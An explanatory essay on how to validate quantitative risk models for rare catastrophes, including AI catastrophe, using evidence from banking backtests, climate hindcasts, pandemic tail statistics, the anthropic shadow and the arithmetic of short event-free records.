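# How to validate a risk model when history has run only once

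## What validation can mean when the outcome has barely happened

A risk model is an explicit account, usually with numbers, of how a harm could arise, how likely it is and how large it would be. Banks use risk models to decide how much capital to hold against bad loans, and governments use them to plan for floods and epidemics. More recently, researchers have started to build them for the harms that advanced artificial intelligence could cause. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modeling into building a scenario, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and then estimating the scenario's likelihood and severity. AI developers also call their products "models", so here "AI system" refers to the product and "risk model" to the account of the danger.

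Validation means gathering evidence on whether a risk model is reliable enough for a stated use. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow will know the next day whether it rained, and after enough such forecasts can check whether rain followed about 70 percent of them. A model of AI catastrophe has no comparable record of outcomes to check against. If the model put the chance of a disaster next year at 1 percent and the year passed without one, that result would fit a rival model's figure of 0.1 percent about equally well. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, yet people build the model to help avoid those outcomes.

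Validation is difficult because history runs only once, so nobody can observe how often an outcome would occur. The Cold War, for example, could have ended without a nuclear exchange either because the risk was always small or because it was large and the world got lucky.

When some record exists, the natural check is an out-of-sample test, which uses data that played no part in building or adjusting the model. Such a test is most valuable for catching structural errors, which are mistakes in what the model includes or how its parts connect, rather than wrong parameter values. If a mortgage model's default rate is too low, a few more years of data will probably correct that parameter. But if the model assumes that house prices in different cities cannot all fall together, the error is structural, and no number of calm years will reveal it.

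### What four fields have to go on

Finance has the most cases. The United States alone went through bank panics in 1907 and the early 1930s, the savings and loan failures of the 1980s and the crisis of 2008. But the rules kept changing. Federal deposit insurance did not exist before 1933, and regulators tightened capital requirements after 2008. Each crisis therefore struck a somewhat different system, and a model that fits one of them well may describe a banking sector that no longer exists.

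Climate scientists can observe only one Earth as it warms. Thermometer records good enough to estimate a global average temperature go back to about 1850. The planet has warmed by somewhat more than one degree Celsius since then, but much of the worry is about warming of several degrees. Researchers can also use ice cores and sediments to study much colder and much warmer climates, though they have to infer the temperatures, and most of those changes happened more slowly than today's warming.

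Pandemic planners have a handful of cases to work from: the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, HIV, and COVID-19. These differ in the pathogen, the medicine available and how people travelled. Smaller, more frequent outbreaks can test parts of a pandemic model, such as how fast an infection passes through a household, but not how the model represents a whole society under strain.

There has been no AI catastrophe, and Jackson and colleagues note that the near misses that might stand in for one are poorly documented. Even in cybersecurity, where incident data are better than in most areas of AI risk, public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether an AI system was involved, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. The record may also get worse, because as attackers make AI part of their ordinary operations, there will be little new data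 on unaided attacks to use as a baseline for measuring what AI adds. The field does have many test scores for AI systems. But as Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability is a source of risk, not a risk itself, so a score on a hacking test is only an input to a risk model. A developer could run thousands of such tests without checking the model's claim about how often harm follows.

### The three parts of validation in banking

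Bank supervisors have had written guidance on validation since 2011, and it helps show which parts of validation are lost when outcomes are missing. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced the 2011 text, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lists three components of validation.

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design. The validator examines the model's assumptions, judgments, data and construction, along with the tests its developers ran. Where the theory is hard to assess directly, comparison with other models may be more practical.
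- **Outcomes analysis** compares what the model produced with what then happened. Back-testing, in which the validator runs this comparison over past periods, is one form of it.
- **Ongoing monitoring** asks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

Of the three components of validation, outcomes analysis is the one that fails when outcomes are missing, and its loss is especially serious for AI risk models. The agencies recommend quantitative outcomes analysis in particular for models whose design relies substantially on expert judgment, because it helps a bank find out how good the judgment was. AI risk models rely on expert judgment because other data are scarce, so they lack this check where a bank supervisor would most want it.

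Validators can still monitor whether a catastrophe model's assumptions hold, even though they can't track changes in its accuracy. Jackson and colleagues propose a register that lists the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for them, and the level of confidence in them. Most of their workshop participants wanted real changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, to trigger reviews, rather than relying on a fixed schedule alone.

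Reviewers can check a model's conceptual soundness without any outcome data, so this is the main check for rare events. They can ask whether the causal steps make sense, and they can vary an input over a wide range to see how much the result changes. If it barely changes, an error in that input matters less. But a coherent and stable model can still be wrong, and reviewers who share the builders' assumptions about the world will tend to pass it. To counter this, the agencies call for "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts with the competence to find faults, enough independence to report them and the standing to get them fixed.

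SR 26-2 is narrow, which limits how directly it can be applied to AI. The agencies expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. They also excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as too new and fast-changing. That exclusion concerns the tools banks use, not models of AI catastrophe, but it means the supervisors with the most practice in validation have not yet written down how to apply it to the newest AI systems. Alongside the guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on the subject (*Model Risk Management*, 2026).

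### Verification, and the more modest goal of adequacy

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in 1994 that validation, in any strong sense, was never possible. Their paper, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, discusses simulations of groundwater and rock chemistry, some of which supported claims about the safety of a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Officials and contractors were calling such models "verified", and the paper replied that nobody can verify a model of a natural system.

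They argue that a statement can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can affect the result. A mathematical proof meets this condition. Their counterexample is a person who promises to stay home and work if it rains. It rains, but the person isn't home because their mother has died. The promise was honest but didn't account for everything that could happen. Models of nature always leave something out too. For example, a hydrologist measures the rock at scattered points and then has to assign values to blocks that may be kilometres across.

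A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but not which assumption is at fault. A successful prediction is arguably harder to interpret, because quite different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel, usually with no way for anyone to notice. Concluding from a good match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, as in "If it rains I stay home; I am home; therefore it is raining." A good match does provide confirmation, which means it raises the probability that the model is sound. Many varied matches raise that probability further, though confirmation is never complete.

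Oreskes and colleagues also had evidence that this matters in practice. Hydrologists sometimes tune a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. Typically the model does badly on the test and they tune it again, so the test data becomes part of the fitting. Other hydrologists had checked the forecasts of old groundwater models that had matched past data well. In a review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Usually either the model's basic picture of the system was wrong (a structural error) or the system had changed in ways the modellers did not foresee. These are only five studies from one discipline, but it is hard to see why forecasts about banks or AI developers would be more accurate than forecasts about aquifers, given that people read forecasts and react to them.

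The philosopher Wendy Parker accepts much of this, but in *Model Evaluation* (2020) she proposes testing a narrower hypothesis, that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Most scientific models contain simplifications that their builders know to be false, so it makes little sense to ask whether the evidence confirms the model as a whole. Asking that can even do harm, because success on one output leads people to trust other outputs without good evidence for them. Roughly, a model is adequate for a purpose in a given context if people who use it in that kind of context are very likely to achieve the purpose. The context covers who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. Parker's example is a storm-surge model that US hurricane forecasters might use to predict whether water along the coast will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. The model can be adequate for that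 purpose even if it misdescribes a good deal about the ocean.

Sometimes an evaluator can test a model's adequacy directly by trying it on a sample of its intended uses. Nobody wants to wait for nuclear reactor breaches to provide such a sample, and no sample can exist for climate projections under several emissions scenarios, because at most one scenario will come true. The evaluator then has to use indirect evidence. An evaluator of a model of how radioactive material would spread might check how well it reproduces the spread of other substances in other places, then give the result less weight if those places were flat and the reactor is among hills. The evaluator can also test single components and inspect the model's design. For example, a climate model whose ocean has no internal currents is plainly inadequate for learning how currents will change, even if it gets other things right.

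After evaluating the CMIP6 generation of climate models, scientists gave some of them less weight, or none, in estimates of future warming, but kept using them for some other variables. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) uses this as its case study.

Adequacy for a purpose is a weak standard when the purpose is set so low that almost any model meets it, a problem Oreskes and colleagues noted in a 1994 footnote. Engineers working on nuclear waste had proposed that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which left open whether the regulations themselves were adequate. Parker's account does not remove this problem, and it gives no rule for adding up indirect evidence. Parker acknowledges the lack of a rule when discussing a model of water policy in the Dutch Rhine delta, whose evaluators asked sensible questions, got favourable answers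 and declared the model adequate without explaining why those answers were enough. Her standard is still the more useful one for rare catastrophes, because it gives the validator a claim that evidence can count for or against, provided that someone fixes the purpose before looking at the results.

### Three uses that need rising standards of evidence

How much the purpose matters is easiest to see with numbers. Take an invented model of one kind of attack. Attackers make 10 attempts a year, half of them get in, a fifth of those that get in do damage, and each success costs $5 million:

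expected yearly loss = 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $5 million = $5 million

**Ranking safeguards** is the least demanding use. Suppose safeguard A halves an attacker's chance of doing damage once inside, from 0.2 to 0.1, while safeguard B lowers the chance of getting in from 0.5 to 0.4. The expected loss falls to $2.5 million with A and $4 million with B, so A is better. If the true number of attempts is 100, ten times the modellers' estimate, the losses rise to $25 million with A and $40 million with B. A is still better, because the error multiplies both losses equally. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that two rival models can disagree widely on the expected damage and still agree on which interventions help most. Structural error can still make a ranking wrong, though. If attackers who meet safeguard A switch to a route that the model omits, A may achieve nothing.

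**Estimating a loss** requires knowing the size of the risk as well as the ranking. An insurer needs it to set a premium, and a company needs it to decide whether safeguard A is worth $10 million a year. A saves $2.5 million a year if there are 10 attempts, which is less than it costs, but $25 million if there are 100. The tenfold error in the number of attempts therefore becomes a tenfold error in the estimated savings.

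**Certifying that risk lies below a threshold** is the most demanding use of a model. Suppose the limit is $20 million a year and the model estimates $5 million. The certificate has to cover every route to harm, including those nobody modelled, so a single omitted route worth $18 million would break the limit even if every number in the model were right. A sum over known scenarios is a lower bound on the total. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues observed that many current methods may give only a lower bound, when setting thresholds requires an upper one. A wrong certificate can also do more harm than a wrong ranking, because it can let a dangerous AI system onto the market rather than waste part of a safety budget. Parker allows that the required reliability can depend on how much is at stake.

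### AI rules that ask for risk models

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of work before anyone has settled how to check it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of the most advanced AI systems. Under its Measure 3.3, signatories commit to modelling each systemic risk they identify with "at least state-of-the-art" methods and to building on written scenarios. They must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, decide whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. In effect,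 signatories commit to the third and hardest of the uses above.

It has much less on how a signatory would know whether to believe the risk model. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but names no method. It sets standards of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility for tests of AI systems, but not for risk models. Signatories may also give their estimate as a word such as "moderate", which no later event could clearly contradict. The nearest thing to outcomes analysis is in the rules on safety margins, which require signatories to allow for uncertainties in their assessments, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but there is no such record for catastrophes that have never happened.

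California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It calls for assessments of catastrophic risk but does not specifically require risk modelling. Large developers must publish those assessments and their results when they release a new or substantially modified AI system, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk, in Jackson and colleagues' summary, as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They find that both the EU and the Californian rules leave the methods largely undefined, and that experts do not agree on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Two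 developers could therefore follow the rules in good faith and publish estimates that differ a hundredfold, and a regulator would have no agreed way to tell which one to trust.

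## First step: calculate what the record can prove

A regulator who receives two estimates that differ a hundredfold can at least check whether the record so far rules out either one. Validators should do this calculation first. It takes a few minutes and shows how much of the answer can come from data and how much has to come from argument.

### What an empty record rules out

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability, p, in every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of getting through a single year is then 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a long quiet run unlikely. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of p if it would produce a record this quiet less than 5 percent of the time, which they describe as ruling it out at 95 percent confidence. The borderline value solves

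(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The fourth root of 0.05 is about 0.47, so four years without an event exclude only annual probabilities above about 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit below 1 percent takes 299 years without an event.

| Event-free years | Excludes annual probabilities above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
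| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For records of 30 years or more, 3/n is a good approximation of the limit. To cut the limit to a tenth, a validator needs a record ten times as long.

Counting in smaller units does not strengthen the evidence. Four quiet years contain 1,461 quiet days, which rule out daily probabilities above about 0.2 percent. A daily risk of that size compounds to 53 percent over a year, the same limit that counting in years gives.

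The 53 percent limit is an upper bound on the annual risk, not an estimate of it. Four quiet years give no reason to think the true risk is anywhere near that high. Someone with good grounds for believing the risk is one in a million can keep believing it. So can someone who believes it is 20 percent, since a 20 percent annual risk produces four quiet years 41 percent of the time.

### Choosing between two models

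A regulator often has a narrower problem than finding the limit. They have two models and need to know how far the record should shift someone's confidence from one to the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability that one model gives to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gives to it.

Say that one model puts the annual risk at 0.1 percent and its rival puts it at 5 percent. Then five years pass quietly.

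- Under the 0.1 percent model, the chance of five quiet years is 0.999^5, or 99.5 percent.
- Under the 5 percent model, it is 0.95^5, or 77.4 percent.

The ratio is 1.29 to 1 in favor of the lower estimate. A regulator who started out undecided should now give that estimate a 56 percent chance of being the better one, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 50. The ratio would reach 20 to 1 after 60 years without an event, or after about 330 years if the models gave annual probabilities of 0.1 percent and 1 percent.

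A single catastrophe, on the other hand, would favour the 5 percent model by 50 to 1 at once.

### Even daily data test weakly

Banks have much more data, because a trading desk makes a profit or a loss every working day. The usual measure of its risk is value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed only on a stated fraction of days. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) gives the example of a one-day, 1 percent value at risk of $10 million, which means that the bank should lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. Supervisors call such a day an exception. An accurate model should have two or three exceptions in a 250-day trading year.

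The standard way to check the count comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. If a is the promised exception rate, x is the number of exceptions in T days, and f is the observed rate x/T, the test computes

2 × ln[ ((1 − f)/(1 − a))^(T − x) × (f/a)^x ]

The score is zero when the observed rate equals the predicted one, and it grows as they move apart. Four exceptions in a year give a score that an accurate model would reach or exceed about 38 percent of the time, so they are not a reason for concern. Ten give a score that an accurate model would reach much less than 1 percent of the time.

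The test is less reliable when a model is only moderately wrong. Suppose a bank reports a loss that it says it will exceed on 1 percent of days but actually exceeds on 3 percent. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, its capital will be about 20 percent too small. Campbell reports that with a year of data and a threshold of eight exceptions, the test detects the error only 65 percent of the time. Two years of data raise that to about 90 percent, but the supervisor has to wait the extra year. Validators of catastrophe models never have any exceptions to count, and Campbell warns that the formula, as written, then fails because it requires the logarithm of zero.

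The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), part of the international standards for bank supervision, introduced a traffic-light system based on the number of exceptions. Under the current rules in the Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank with up to four exceptions in 250 days is in the green zone. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone and raise its capital requirement. Ten or more put it in the red zone, and the supervisor may forbid it to use the model. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these limits. "Coverage" means the share of days on which the loss stays within the model's figure, which should be 99 percent.

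| Zone | Exceptions | True coverage 99% | True coverage 98% | True coverage 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model with 98 percent coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should but still lands in the green zone 44 percent of the time. An accurate model is only about twice as likely to land there. The Basel Committee acknowledges that no single cut-off would both pass most accurate models and catch most inaccurate ones, so it added an amber zone, in which supervisors ask for more information.

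All this concerns losses that a bank should expect two or three times a year. A bank could pass every year and still badly misjudge how much it would lose on the worst day in a decade.

### What weakens a record further

The figures so far are the best case, because they assume that every observation is independent and that the risk never changes.

**Dependence** between exceptions means that a record contains less evidence than its length suggests. In Campbell's example, four exceptions on consecutive days leave a bank in the green zone, while eight that are spread out raise its capital requirement. The run of four may be the worse sign, since it suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn. Exceptions clustered at many banks in March 2020. According to the Federal Reserve's *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021), they jumped at the start of the month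 and stayed high until near its end. The Federal Reserve also found that other standard value-at-risk models would have had about as many exceptions, so switching to one of them would not have helped. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) reports similar clustering at the level of trading desks. Exceptions in the previous ten business days helped predict new ones, and more strongly so during the crisis.

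Twenty banks that fail in the same three weeks for the same reason are closer to one observation than to twenty. The same applies to AI developers that build similar systems by similar methods. Five developers with four quiet years each count as 20 independent trials only if a flaw in one company's systems would probably be absent from the others'. Counting them that way lowers the limit on each developer's own annual risk from 53 percent to 14 percent.

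**Changing conditions** mean that old data can misstate current risk. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) gathered records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and found that the number per year varied ninefold. They measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918–1920 had an average waiting time of 91 years when it struck, but 400 years at the outbreak rate of 2000 to 2019. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years, which is wrong for both periods. If new diseases emerge three times as often in the coming decades, which they consider consistent with recent trends, the average wait would fall to 127 years.

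**Growing exposure** matters particularly for a new technology. Nuclear engineers count accidents per reactor-year because a year with 400 reactors is a tougher test than a year with four. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were proportional to how much people use AI, and use doubled every year, four quiet years would contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of exposure, and the fifth year alone would contain 16. The upper limit on the risk in that fifth year would be 96 percent, compared with 53 percent if use had stayed constant.

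### Heavy tails

Some kinds of harm have a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would imply. A few of these events can account for most of the damage, so a record that lacks them gives a badly misleading average. For example, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million.

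Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to only the largest observations. A tail parameter determines how fat the curve's tail is. When the parameter is above 1, the curve has no finite average, so the average of a sample never settles, however much data is added. They estimated the parameter at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. On that estimate alone, a value below 1 is quite possible, but their other checks also suggested a value above 1.

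The average cannot really be infinite, because no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data so that the death toll could not exceed the world's population, then 7.7 billion, and recalculated the average. The corrected average is higher than the recorded one because it accounts for epidemics that have not happened yet. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, it rose from 13.9 million to 20.1 million, and with smaller epidemics included, it rose from 4.9 million to 7 million.

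But the same 72 epidemics also fit a less extreme curve. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve and the average is finite. When he generated artificial epidemics from it and ran the same diagnostic checks, the artificial data looked just like the real data, including the features Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. For the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths, Corral's test could not distinguish between the two curves.

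The two curves give very different estimates beyond the range of the data. With Corral's fitted values, the fat-tailed curve implies that about 1 in 35 epidemics that kill at least 33,000 people would go on to kill a billion, while the log-normal implies about 1 in 240. The 2,500-year record isn't enough to determine which is right.

Marani and colleagues also found a fat tail in their own, larger dataset, which is some evidence for Cirillo and Taleb's view, but deaths were known for only 182 of the 395 epidemics. The definition of the event can also matter as much as the curve. At the observed death rate, an epidemic like COVID-19 should recur about every 59 years. If it would have been eight times as intense without lockdowns and other measures, the figure is 209 years. In a conference abstract of the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further and estimated that a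 pandemic killing most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years on average, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. Nothing since 1600 comes close to such an event, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

The same method can give very different answers when people use different inputs. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published estimates of existential hazards, describes two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape and spread, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

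### The anthropic shadow

A study of past losses that uses only the banks still open today will miss the worst cases. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the geological record has a similar gap. If an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to find the crater. They call this gap the anthropic shadow and conclude that past frequencies understate the risk of extinction.

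The simplest example from Ćirković and colleagues is a supervolcano with a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period and a 10 percent chance that humanity survives an eruption. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The real chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the eruption gets deadlier, and for an event that always kills everyone, they say that historical frequencies deserve no confidence. They apply the argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, wherever the estimates rely mainly on traces left on Earth. Telescope counts of asteroids avoid the problem because they don't rely on those traces.

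Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Survivors will tend to find few eruptions in their past, but survival is also more likely where eruptions are rare. Survival is therefore evidence of a low rate, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose that people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, both of which humanity survived. If the chance of an eruption per period is p and the chance of surviving one is q, the probability of this history is p² × (1 − p)^20 × q². Because q² doesn't depend on p, it cancels when we compare values of p. The remaining terms are the same as for a coin that lands heads twice in 22 throws, where p is the chance of heads. This history is about 5,000 times as probable if the eruption rate is one in eleven as it is if the rate is one in two.

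Thomas also explains why the mistake is tempting. Someone who catches only big fish in a wide-meshed net has learned nothing about small ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh is a sign that there are no small fish. Survival is like the second net because it depends on the rate people want to know. Thomas adds that a Martian, who would have existed whatever happened on Earth, should draw the same conclusion from Earth's record as a human.

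The dispute isn't over. Beard and colleagues treat the shadow as a real problem for estimates from history. Thomas's argument also depends on a view about how people should reason when a chance event affects how many people exist, and Thomas expects opponents to contest that view. Still, the cancellation is hard to fault in the toy model, and the original argument doesn't account for it.

If Thomas is right, we can use humanity's own record as evidence. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, which, by the formula at the start of this section, excludes a constant natural extinction risk above roughly 1 in 67,000 a year. This limit covers asteroids and volcanoes, but not dangers that have existed for only a small part of those 200,000 years.

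### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When the record is too short, modellers often turn to theory and calculate a very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

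Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The case where the report is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, almost entirely because the report might be wrong.

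A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, generous. Ord and colleagues cite a study of the biomedical literature which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. Many flawed papers never face retraction at all. Flaws can enter at three levels:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.
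- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues' main case is particle accelerators. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, an influential safety analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, far higher than the estimate. Ord and colleagues also report an actual flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark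 and Bostrom noticed that the safety case had ignored the anthropic shadow. Thomas would say that this was no flaw. That competent people still disagree about whether a famous safety argument was sound supports doubting very small risk estimates.

Errors can go either way, but when an estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be much higher and only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues agree that doubt of this kind never goes away, but note that independent arguments reduce it. The safety case for black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider relied on several such arguments. Theory suggested that any black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced ones that did damage. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars limited how fast a black hole could grow.

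Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what value to give the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, yet their result depends heavily on it. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is two in a billion, only double the report's figure. A safety analyst who uses the formula therefore has to defend an estimate of this chance too, because the formula alone does not prove that a small risk is really a thousand times larger.

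For AI, the chance of an error in the model affects low risk estimates far more than high ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If someone's estimate is 10 percent, a small chance of error in the model barely changes it. But a developer that claims a one-in-a-million risk for a new AI system is also claiming that the chance of a serious mistake in its analysis, multiplied by the chance of disaster given such a mistake, is below one in a million.

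### Four quiet years of AI

ChatGPT brought the current kind of AI system to the general public in November 2022, and no AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years since. On the simplest assumptions, this record rules out models that put the annual risk above 53 percent. It also counts mildly against a model that puts the risk at 10 percent a year, because four years without a catastrophe are 1.5 times as likely under a model that puts it at 0.1 percent. That difference is too small to justify changing a safety policy.

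Those assumptions are generous, because the AI systems of 2022 could do much less than today's. A validator who thinks that only the last six months are comparable can exclude only annual risks above 99.7 percent, even if those months passed without a catastrophe. The anthropic shadow hardly matters here. Most of the catastrophes that regulators worry about would leave plenty of people to record them, and for the rest, four years is too short to prove much, whether or not the validator corrects for the shadow.

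"Nothing has happened yet" is a poor argument for safety. It also doesn't support high estimates of risk, which need other support. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares the situation with that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They also lacked large statistical trials and had to rely on expert judgment.

Ord and colleagues recommend also checking a model's predictions of smaller, more frequent harms, because the record is more useful for testing these. For example, if a model implies that AI-assisted attacks will shut down three hospitals a year on average, and the attacks are independent, there is only a 5 percent chance of a year without any shutdowns. A single such year would be enough to reject the model. For this test to work, the modellers have to state the smaller predictions in advance, and somebody has to keep a reliable count. Passing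 it justifies some trust in the model for harms of that size, but the model's tail could still be wrong, as the tail of at least one of the two curves, Corral's or Cirillo and Taleb's, must be.

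## Second step: test the model on a past it was not fitted to

An out-of-sample test can show that a risk model has the mechanism wrong, even when the record is too short to show how often a catastrophe happens. Climate scientists have done more of this testing than anyone else.

### How tuning spoils a hindcast

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how heat, air and water move between them. The atmospheric boxes are typically around 100 kilometres wide, far too large to show a single cloud. Modellers therefore represent clouds with simplified formulas that contain numbers nobody can measure directly. They choose these numbers partly by trying different values until the model produces a realistic climate, a process called tuning.

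A hindcast is a model's reconstruction of a past period, compared with the record of that period. It is a weaker test if the modellers have already seen the record. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that hindcasts are not always independent of tuning. The developers of one German model, MPI-ESM1.2, openly adjusted its clouds so that the model would match the warming since the nineteenth century. The record can also influence a model informally, because a team will look for a bug if its new model shows no warming in the twentieth century but has little reason to look if the model matches the record.

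A good hindcast can hide large errors in a model, as an invented example shows. Forcing is the change in the Earth's heat balance, in watts per square metre, caused by something like added carbon dioxide. Warming is roughly the forcing multiplied by how strongly the climate responds to it. Greenhouse gases have a positive forcing. Fine particles from burning fuel have a negative forcing because they reflect sunlight, but scientists are much less sure of its size. Suppose two models make different assumptions about the particles' forcing, and greenhouse forcing later doubles while clean-air laws halve the particles' effect.

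| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Response (°C per unit of forcing) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Past forcing (gases minus particles) | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 3.0 − 1.75 = 1.25 |
| Past warming | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Future forcing | 6.0 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 6.0 − 0.875 = 5.125 |
| Future warming | 2.75°C | 4.1°C |

Both models reproduce the past exactly, but their forecasts differ by more than a degree. In model B, the response and the cooling effect might both be too strong and cancel each other out, and we could not detect this from the hindcast.

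### Fifty years of warming projections, scored

A forecast published before the data exist is a much cleaner test, because nobody can have tuned the model to them. The test takes a long time, though, since the warming has to become large enough to stand out from the climate's natural variation.

Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with five temperature records. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to the end of 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came earlier. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if its warming trend did not differ significantly from the observed trend. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

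But a climate projection combines a claim about physics with a guess about how much people will emit, and climate modellers have no special ability to foresee the second. Eight of the 17 had assumed forcings that differed significantly from what happened. Hausfather and colleagues did not rerun the old models with the right emissions. They divided each projection's warming by the forcing that it assumed, did the same for the real world, and compared the results on a common scale:

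implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections passed.

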